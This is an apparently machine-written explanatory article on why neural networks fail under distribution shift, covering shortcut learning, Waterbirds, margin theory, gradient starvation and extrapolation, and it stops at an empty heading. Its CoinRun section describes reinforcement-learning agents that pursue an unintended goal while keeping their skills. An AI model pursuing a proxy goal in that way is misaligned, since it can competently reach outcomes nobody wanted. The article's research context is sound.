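# How neural networks generalise to unseen data, and how human guidance in training might help

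## Training data, new data and the gap between them

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on data it was not trained on. Neural networks, the models behind current image classifiers and chatbots, usually generalise well to new examples that resemble their training data and often poorly to examples that differ from it. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such failures, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs in which nearly all the cows stand on grass. The classifier's answer can come to depend on the grass, and it then fails on a cow in a desert. The grass is a shortcut, a property that predicts the answer in the training data but stops doing so when the data shift. The animal's shape is a core feature, one that determines the right answer wherever the model is used. A person looking at the photographs knows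 which is the shortcut and which is the core feature, and much research tries to get that knowledge into training through extra labels, markings on images, new examples, preferences or written explanations.

### Networks and ordinary training

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and computes an output $f_\theta(x)$, such as a probability for each class. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 25 million parameters.

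Training requires $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$, a number that is small when the output matches the label and large when it does not. Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters that make the average loss on the training examples, the empirical risk, as small as possible:

$$\hat{R}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

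The training program searches in small steps. For a batch of examples, it calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

What matters to a user is the loss on the data the model will meet later. Let $P$ be the training distribution, meaning the source of the training examples treated as a probability distribution, and let $Q$ be the target distribution, the source of the data in use. The risk on the target distribution is the expected loss there:

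$$R_Q(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\big]$$

The difference between $P$ and $Q$ is called distribution shift, and examples from a source other than $P$ are out-of-distribution (OOD). The empirical risk does not depend on $Q$, so ERM lowers the risk on $Q$ only to the extent that $Q$ resembles $P$, or that the rule that fits $P$ also happens to fit $Q$.

### Held-out data

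Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and report the score on the held-out part. This reveals memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training examples would do badly on new ones. With 10,000 held-out examples, the score is typically within a percentage point of the true accuracy on $P$.

However, the held-out score only estimates performance on data drawn from $P$. Jiang and colleagues recount that networks for detecting pneumonia have relied on metal tokens that appear in chest X-rays from particular hospitals. Held-out scans from the same hospitals contain the same tokens, so relying on them raises a network's held-out score.

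Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, measured how much performance drops on ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. A network that looked for tumours in tissue slides was right on 93.2% of held-out slides from the hospitals in its training data, but on 70.3% of slides from another hospital. Some of that drop could be because the other hospital's slides are harder. Harder images cannot explain the gap in a second comparison, which used photographs of wheat fields. A model trained without fields from the test regions scored 49.6% at locating heads of wheat there, while a model whose training data included some of those fields scored 63.3%. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops, and they describe other real shifts that did little damage, so their figures are better evidence of how bad a shift can be than of how bad it usually is.

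On many benchmarks, held-out scores at least appear to rank models correctly, so that the best model on $P$ is also the best on $Q$. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, traced part of this pattern to averaging. They searched the OOD test sets for coherent subsets in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted data, and found some that made up more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article about this work, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, although their average there looked good. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes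 the pattern to the benchmarks, many of which contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of models that rely on shortcuts. That would also explain why ERM so often outperforms methods designed to beat it.

There is also still no dependable way to predict how much accuracy a model will lose on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate accuracy on such data without labels, and reports that they fail on datasets with strong shortcuts.

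### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution over inputs and labels has two parts, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$: how often each input occurs, and which label goes with it.

In **covariate shift**, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. The tissue slides come close to this, because another hospital's imaging changes how the slides look but not which tissue is tumour.

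In **subpopulation shift**, the data consist of groups whose proportions change. The training distribution is a mixture $P=\sum_g \pi_g P_g$, where $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$ and $\pi_g$ is the group's share. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* that adjusting the shares $\pi_g$ can represent any shift of this kind. Koh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags toxic online comments. Some demographic groups are mentioned in few of the training comments, and the classifier can learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. It was right on 92.2% of comments overall and on 56.0% in the group where it did worst.

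The relation between input and label can also change, which researchers often call **concept drift**. Koh and colleagues mention medicine, where clinical procedures and the definition of a label change over time, so the correct label for the same patient record may be different a few years later. No fixed rule can be right both before and after such a change. Under covariate shift, one rule can in principle work for both distributions, and the difficulty is finding it.

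*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which the relation between a feature and the label changes after training. Each object has a shape, which predicts the label about 85% of the time in both training and test data, and a colour, which agrees with the label in 98% of training cases but only 2% of test cases. ERM reached about 14% accuracy on the test cases, while a rule based on shape alone stayed near 85%. Colour was the better predictor in the training data, so only knowledge from outside that data could have given a reason to distrust it.

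These categories overlap, and usage varies. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), for instance, reserves "subpopulation shift" for a change in how common each class is. The category can also depend on which part of the input one considers. If new photographs show cows in deserts instead of pastures, the relation between the whole photograph and the label "cow" stays the same, but the relation between the background and the label changes.

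### Why some inductive bias is unavoidable

A finite training set does not determine the answers for inputs outside it. Suppose each input consists of three yes-or-no properties, which makes eight possible inputs, and the training set covers five of them. The other three can be labelled yes or no in $2^3=8$ ways, all consistent with the training data. Whatever a learner predicts for those three inputs, it gets an average of 1.5 right across the eight labellings, the same as guessing by coin toss.

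The "no free lunch" theorems, proved in the 1990s, show that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible two-class problems. A learner that beats chance on some problems must therefore have an inductive bias, which is a preference for some rules over others that also fit the training data.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that people draw too pessimistic a conclusion from the no free lunch theorems. The theorems average over all possible problems, and almost all of those have no pattern. The paper measures pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. At most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more, but real datasets can be compressed a great deal. Neural networks are also biased towards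 simple patterns, even on data they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and found that the networks still favoured the true labels over random ones. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, assigned higher probability to simple continuations of number sequences.

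This is a good reply for new examples from the same source as the training data. Goldblum and colleagues treat failure on out-of-distribution (OOD) data as a separate matter. Simplicity helps less there, because a shortcut can be simple too. Networks tend to learn the simplest predictive pattern first, which is known as simplicity bias, and this may even lead them to rely on the grass in a picture rather than the cow.

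No learner can do well under every possible distribution shift. Two rules can fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs, a condition called underspecification. In a two-class problem, if the target distribution contains only inputs on which the rules disagree and the labels follow one rule, the other rule scores zero. The learner cannot tell from the training data which rule the labels will follow. A claim that a method "generalises out of distribution" therefore means little until someone specifies the shifts.

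### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that isolates the effect of a single known shortcut. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background, while in the test set each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds.

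Class and background together define four groups. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the number of images in each.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | right |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | wrong |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | wrong |
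| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | right |

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise would be right for 1,057 + 3,498 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On the balanced test set, it would be right for 2,897 of 5,794, exactly half. It would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The rule would also score about 95% on a held-out sample with the same mix as the training set, so only someone who sorted the errors by background would notice the problem.

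For this reason, researchers who use Waterbirds report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. A model with 80% worst-group accuracy will therefore score at least 80% however the proportions change, provided the images within each group stay the same. This guarantee does not cover images outside the four groups, such as birds in a city.

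Experiments on Waterbirds normally start with a network already trained on other photographs. This earlier training, on a large, general body of data, is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a smaller, more specific dataset, here the 4,795 bird images.

Liu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 90.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 64.9% with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had found 97.3% and 60.0%. Sagawa's average is higher partly because it weights each group by its share of the training set, where the mismatched groups make up 5%. Sagawa's network also classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so its training record showed no sign of the low worst-group accuracy either.

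The network learned something about birds, since the background rule would have scored zero on its worst group. Some of its remaining errors were unrelated to the background. When Liu and colleagues removed the backgrounds and trained and tested on the birds alone, worst-group accuracy reached 85.6%, so the background accounts for about 21 points of the shortfall. Other tasks also show a gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found 94.8% average and 41.1% worst-group accuracy for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the shortcut. For judging whether one sentence contradicts another, where words like "never" were the shortcut, the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

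Liu and colleagues also tested a harsher version, in which the training set contained no mismatched images. Worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell to 46.4%. Labelling these training images by background instead of by bird would produce identical labels, so no computation on the labels can determine which task the labeller intended. A person could name the intended task in one word.

Failures on shifted data have two broad causes. Training may settle on the wrong rule when a better one also fits the data, as when a network trained on Waterbirds classifies birds by their backgrounds. Or the training data may contain nothing relevant to a new case, so the network's answer is a guess even if training has found the best rule the data could support.

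## Why training settles on rules that later fail

When two rules fit the training data equally well, chance sometimes determines which one the network learns. Often, however, training favours the shortcut, and researchers have traced this to the network's architecture, the loss function and the way gradient descent (the stepwise search that ERM uses) changes the parameters.

### Underspecification

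D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example of underspecification with only two parameters. In a standard model of epidemics, $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and $D$ is the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both fit the early data, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with ten infectious days, and about 5% with two. The pair of values that the fitting program returns depends on where its search starts.

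The same thing happens with neural networks, which have millions of parameters. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the held-out photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on the pixelated ones. They also fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the copies did about equally well on the test data, but some associated professions with men or women much more strongly than others did.

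Some shortcuts do not come from underspecification. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and their suspicion may rest on information that is missing from the photograph. If so, the best predictor for such photographs has to use the ink, and every well-trained model will share the defect of relying on it. In an underspecified problem, a model without the defect would score just as well on the training distribution, and the difficulty is getting training to produce it.

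### Shortcut learning

Shortcut learning means learning a rule that works on held-out data from the training distribution but fails on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels or location. A simple fully connected network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

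Most people would have used shape, but the training pictures fit all three rules. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. The choice of architecture alone can rule out a shortcut, but only if someone has anticipated that shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

If chance alone decided between equally good rules, networks trained with different seeds would learn different shortcuts. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with images of simple objects that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training set, each class had its own colour, shape, size and orientation, so any one of these cues was enough to get every label right. The test images mixed the cues, so a small blue triangle, for instance, would get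 one label from a network that used size and another from a network that used colour.

The group trained three kinds of network ten times each, and all three relied on colour. Their accuracy was near 100% when measured against labels based on colour. Two of the three scored about 33% on every other cue, which is chance for three classes. The third, a small ResNet, also relied somewhat on size, less on shape and least on orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the valid cues, the networks relied on size instead. With photographs of faces, networks tended to use ethnicity before gender and gender before age, though this tendency was weaker.

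To measure how simple each cue was, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn to label the training images by that cue with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. The order is the same as the one in which the ResNet used the cues.

A possible reason is that simple functions take up more of the parameter space. If one picks a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function $f$ is roughly bounded by

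$$p(f)\lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a>0$ and $b$ are constants. Each increase in complexity thus cuts the bound by a constant factor, and there should be far more parameter settings that classify by colour than by orientation. In line with this, when Scimeca and colleagues started training near a network that classified by shape, size or orientation, the result drifted back to colour as they moved the starting point further away.

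However, this preference for simple rules does not fully explain shortcut learning. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that simplicity bias describes what a network learns early in training, but does not explain why the network doesn't learn a more predictive core feature later. Networks also rely on shortcuts when the core feature is just as simple as the shortcut.

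### Margins

Let the labels be $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and let the model's answer be the sign of its score $f(x)$. The margin of an example is $y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the answer is right and grows as the score moves further in the correct direction. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights even after the model gets every training example right.

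A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features. Mathematicians have shown that if some weighted sum classifies every training example correctly, the weights converge in direction to the max-margin solution, which is the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Suppose that each training example has a core feature equal to $y$ and a shortcut equal to $3y$. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, every margin is $w_1+3w_2$, so the max-margin solution is

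$$\min_{w_1,\,w_2}\; w_1^2+w_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_1+3w_2\ge 1,\qquad\text{which gives } (w_1,w_2)=(0.1,\,0.3).$$

The squares of these weights add up to 0.1. A model that used only the core feature would need the weights $(1, 0)$, whose squares add up to 1. The shortcut has larger values, so a smaller weight on it gives the same margin. Gradient descent moves the weights in the same direction from the first step. Each example changes the two weights in the ratio 1 to 3, so weights that start at zero keep that ratio throughout training.

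If the shortcut reverses, so that a new example has the core feature $y$ and the shortcut $-3y$, the margin is $0.1-0.9=-0.8$ and the model's answer is wrong. With a training shortcut of $by$ instead of $3y$, the weights are in the ratio 1 to $b$ and the margin after reversal is proportional to $1-b^2$. The model therefore fails whenever the shortcut is larger than the core feature, even though the core feature is just as simple and predicted every training label perfectly.

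A single counterexample would fix the problem here. If one training example has the core feature $y$ and the shortcut $-3y$, the weights must also satisfy $w_1-3w_2\ge 1$. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are $(1,0)$, so the shortcut no longer affects the output. Real training sets usually contain counterexamples (Waterbirds has 240 mismatched images), but networks still rely on the shortcut.

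### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) sought to explain this in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* by studying tasks that ought to be easy. The core features completely determine the label and have the same distribution in training and test data. The shortcut takes only two values in training, is independent of the core features within each class, and is given to the model as a separate number. These conditions rule out more obvious explanations, such as core features too noisy to predict the label on their own. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear models can still fail in two ways.

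The first comes from the geometry of the data. In the example above, every point was equally easy to classify by its core feature. In real data, some points are harder than others, and a larger dataset contains more of the hard ones. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the size of the weights needed to give every example a margin of 1 grew with the number of examples. Fitting the whole dataset with core features alone therefore takes large weights. A model can instead use the shortcut for the majority of examples, where the shortcut is right, and the core features for the minority, where it is wrong. This takes smaller weights because the minority is small, so the max-margin solution uses the shortcut.

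Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the minority by core features alone, divided by the size needed to fit the whole dataset that way. If the shortcut is $+1$ or $-1$, its weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ in the max-margin solution satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

If $r=0.04$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. As the minority grows and $r$ approaches 1, the upper bound approaches zero. Nagarajan and colleagues observed the growth of the weights but did not prove it. Their argument covered linear models, but they saw similar failures in deep networks. When they drew a line on each photograph in a colour that predicted the class only during training, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points on the shifted images.

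The other failure is statistical and depends on how many examples follow the shortcut. Suppose the core feature is $y$, and the shortcut equals $y$ in a fraction $p$ of the training examples and $-y$ in the rest. The max-margin solution gives this shortcut no weight, but gradient descent takes a very long time to get there. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so they affect the weights about equally. Those that follow the shortcut increase its weight and the rest decrease it, so it grows $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ times as fast as the core feature's weight, or 90% as fast when $p=0.95$. The counterexamples later push it back, but by then the losses are small, so the steps are too. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that the shortcut's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving that share requires squaring the training time, for example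 from a thousand steps to a million.

In ordinary data, both kinds of skew occur together. To separate them, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. Training on both copies gave a baseline. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates do not change the max-margin solution, because it depends only on which points are in the dataset. The networks still became more sensitive to changes in the shortcut, on both digits and photographs, so the imbalance in numbers was harmful by itself.

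They also proved that a linear model on one of these easy tasks does not rely on the shortcut if neither skew is present. They do not claim this for deep networks on harder tasks, where they expect further causes of failure.

### Gradient starvation

With cross-entropy loss, learning one feature also slows the learning of others. The gradient of the loss with respect to an example's score has magnitude $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the example's margin. This is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a network has learned a shortcut well enough to give most examples large margins, those examples have almost no further influence on training, and the network may never learn the core feature they contain.

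Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They thought it might partly explain why networks generalise well, since a network that concentrates on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual examples. However, such a network also misses rare but informative features.

In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues formally defined one feature as starving another if strengthening the first in the data reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength, and showed it in a small experiment with two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network used both axes and learned a curved boundary. When the researchers shifted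 the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network ignored the vertical axis almost entirely. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual techniques against overfitting did not change this.

A remedy called spectral decoupling adds a penalty $\lambda f(x)^2$ to the loss, where $f(x)$ is the network's score and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages very large scores, so the strongest feature cannot grow without limit and weaker features continue to develop.

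### Gradients and cross-entropy

Puli and colleagues explain the success of this penalty differently. They built a dataset in which the core feature equals the label and the shortcut is ten times as large. The shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. Each example also contains 298 random numbers unrelated to the label. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right, but scored below 40% on the test set. Its test accuracy was still not above chance after 50,000 passes through the training data.

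About 100 of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. In the earlier calculation, one counterexample was enough to make the model ignore the shortcut, because the model had no other way to fit that example. Here the model could use the random numbers to memorise all 100. Puli and colleagues proved that using the shortcut and memorising the counterexamples takes smaller weights than using the core feature when the shortcut is large, there are few counterexamples and there are many random numbers. This can happen even in a model with fewer parameters than training examples.

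In this dataset, the shortcut adds no information about the label, since the core feature already determines it. A model that ignored the shortcut could also have driven the training loss to zero. Gradient descent on cross-entropy creates the problem because it tends towards the max-margin solution, and the distribution shift then reveals it. The paper's title refers to a different, common explanation of shortcut learning, in which the shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution and becomes harmful because of the shift.

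Puli and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that training aims for the same margin on every example instead of ever larger ones. A model that relies on the shortcut has large margins where the shortcut is right and smaller ones where it is wrong. In their dataset, only the core feature gives every example the same margin. With spectral decoupling, one of four such losses they tested, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 81.4% on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and from 60.1% to 69.9% on toxic comments, averaged over two training runs. These runs used group labels to choose the training settings. Without any group labels, the gains were between 7 and 13 points. Training took no longer than with ERM.

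Equal margins do not help if the training data contain no counterexamples. When the core feature is always $y$ and the shortcut is always $3y$, the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$ already give every example a margin of exactly 1. The theory also assumes that the core feature determines the label perfectly and that the model can detect it. On Waterbirds, networks still make errors when the backgrounds are removed, so the background probably gives them some information about the harder birds. The common explanation may therefore account for part of the failure there.

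### Feature contamination

In all of these accounts, the shortcut predicts the label during training. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Feature Contamination* that networks also learn background features that do not predict the label. The cause is the non-linear step in each unit, commonly a ReLU, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit that outputs zero for an example receives no update from it.

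Suppose a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, so it carries no information about the label. In a linear unit, examples of one class push the weight on the background up by 0.5 on average, examples of the other push it down by 0.5, and the two cancel. During training, however, many ReLU units start to respond to nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Almost all the pushes on the weight are then upward, so it grows, and the unit responds to both core and background features. If the background later changes in a way that lowers the unit's input, the unit responds less to the core feature or stops responding.

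Zhang and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks, and proved that it does not occur if the units are linear. They also found signs of it in deep networks. When they added red pixels to photographs at random, regardless of the label, visualisations of the features a ResNet had learned showed clear changes in colour.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger experiment with CLIP, a network trained on a very large and varied collection of images and captions that is unusually robust to distribution shift. They trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations that CLIP and similar models computed for a set of training images. The new networks did about as well as the originals on held-out data. But they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals on shifted versions of ImageNet, and even less of it on two other datasets. The researchers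 argue that spurious correlations cannot explain this, because any correlation in the original representations should harm both networks alike. Underspecification could explain part of it, since two networks that agree on the training images can still differ on others.

In a similar earlier case, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of a set of cat and dog photographs blue and the rest green, independently of the animal. Accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test photographs were green. They attributed the drop to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a background feature is uncorrelated with the label or only looks that way. This distinction matters in practice because balancing the backgrounds across the classes removes a correlation but does not stop contamination.

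### Hidden confounding

ERM often does as well on shifted data as methods designed to beat it, and the choice of benchmarks may not be the only reason. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) propose that the data leave out hidden confounders, which are variables that influence both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, but a table of household data will not include them. When a model is used in a state with different policies, the inputs, the labels and the relation between them can all change together.

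Many methods for distribution shift look for a relation between inputs and label that is the same in every environment, such as a state or hospital. If a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the label, there may be no such relation among the observed variables. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which the outcome rises with the input within every environment, but environments with higher inputs have lower outcomes overall. A line fitted to the pooled data sloped the wrong way, as did the fits from methods that look for a stable relation. Giving the model the mean and spread of the inputs in each environment restored the correct slope. Adding another variable that depended on the confounder improved the predictions further, although that variable had no effect on the outcome.

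This would explain why non-causal features can help on shifted data. Reddy and colleagues compared five methods on eight real tabular datasets, such as health and income records. They trained each method on variables that clearly influence the outcome, then added those that arguably do, and finally used all available variables. The accuracies below are averages on shifted data.

| Method | Causal only | With arguably causal | All variables |
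|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees, ERM) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network (ERM) | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (lowers the worst group's loss) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM (seeks one classifier that is optimal in every environment) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREX (evens out the loss across environments) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method was less accurate when the model was restricted to clearly causal variables. Most of the gain from adding other variables came from the arguably causal ones, and adding the rest slightly lowered accuracy for three of the five methods. The comparison between methods is less certain, because these figures average over randomly chosen training settings, and a method that is sensitive to them will look worse than it would after tuning. Reddy and colleagues infer that the real data has confounders because the inputs, the labels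 and the relation between them all shift, but those shifts could have other causes.

The disagreement with Puli and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two groups study different kinds of task. A photograph of a bird normally contains enough information to identify it, so the background can only mislead the network or substitute for something the network failed to detect. But a household's records do not determine whether it receives food stamps, and a variable with no causal role may be the best available clue to the missing information. Telling a model to ignore all non-causal features would therefore probably improve its identification of birds but make it worse at predicting which households receive food stamps.

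### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

The same ambiguity between rules arises in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, so going for the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

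In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities on shifted data but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one the reward was meant to encourage. "Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour. This differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that fails in this way, because it can use its abilities to reach states that nobody wanted.

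The success rate alone can be misleading, because an agent heading for the end of a level will often run into the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin could be anywhere, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive rather than any tendency to seek the coin.

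Langosco and colleagues found related behaviour in mazes. One agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so it again followed colour rather than shape. In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key, and chests outnumbered keys during training. When keys were plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Their shortcut was to collect keys, which had always been a useful step towards the goal in training.

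More varied training levels reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. In the maze game, by contrast, agents kept heading for the top right corner unless the region where the cheese could appear during training was quite large.

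The few Waterbirds images that contradict the shortcut do not stop a network from relying on the background, perhaps because a large network can memorise those images and use the background for the rest. CoinRun automatically generates a great many levels, so learning to look for the coin may be easier for an agent than memorising its position in each one.

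## Inputs and combinations the training data never covered

A network can also fail on inputs its training data didn't cover, such as numbers beyond the training range or a familiar car seen from a new angle. The network still produces an answer, and its architecture and loss function largely determine that answer.

### Extrapolation in straight lines

For a single input $x$, a ReLU unit computes $\max(0,\,wx+b)$. Its graph is flat on one side of $x=-b/w$ and a sloping line on the other. A network with one layer of these units adds their outputs, giving a chain of straight segments with at most one bend per unit. Training puts the bends where they reduce the loss on the examples. Past the last bend, the output continues in a straight line.

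Suppose the network learns $y=x^2$ from examples with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The curve has a slope of 2 at $x=1$, so a well-fitted network roughly follows the tangent $y=2x-1$ beyond that point. It predicts about 5 instead of 9 at $x=3$, and about 19 instead of 100 at $x=10$.

More examples from the same range do not change this. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted $y=x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$ with networks of twelve ReLU units. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error inside that range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly by moving the bends to better places. Outside the range, there was still no training data to produce bends. Smoother units have the same problem. A network of 64 GELU units, a type common in language models, gave about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the correct value is 40,000. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, and a network of them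 levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear, though possibly only far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimal steps, approaches linearity quickly. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of its predictions approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ at distance $t$. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became almost perfectly linear as soon as inputs left the training range, and the networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots.

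Neural networks can extrapolate well when the true function is linear, but only if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, the errors outside the training data became much larger. They connect this to shortcuts. If a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the guarantee of extrapolation for linear functions no longer applies.

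A person who knows the form of the answer can build it into the network. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with quadratic units extrapolated quadratics well, but a four-layer one did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a graph requires repeatedly taking a minimum. If the architecture already takes the minimum, the network only has to learn a linear function, and it can handle graphs larger than any it was trained on.

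Rocha and colleagues go further and argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This is plausible when the model must predict an exact quantity. It seems too strict for classification, where the score only has to fall on the correct side of a boundary. A model that uses a straight line where the true relationship is a curve will often still classify correctly.

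### Drifting towards a constant

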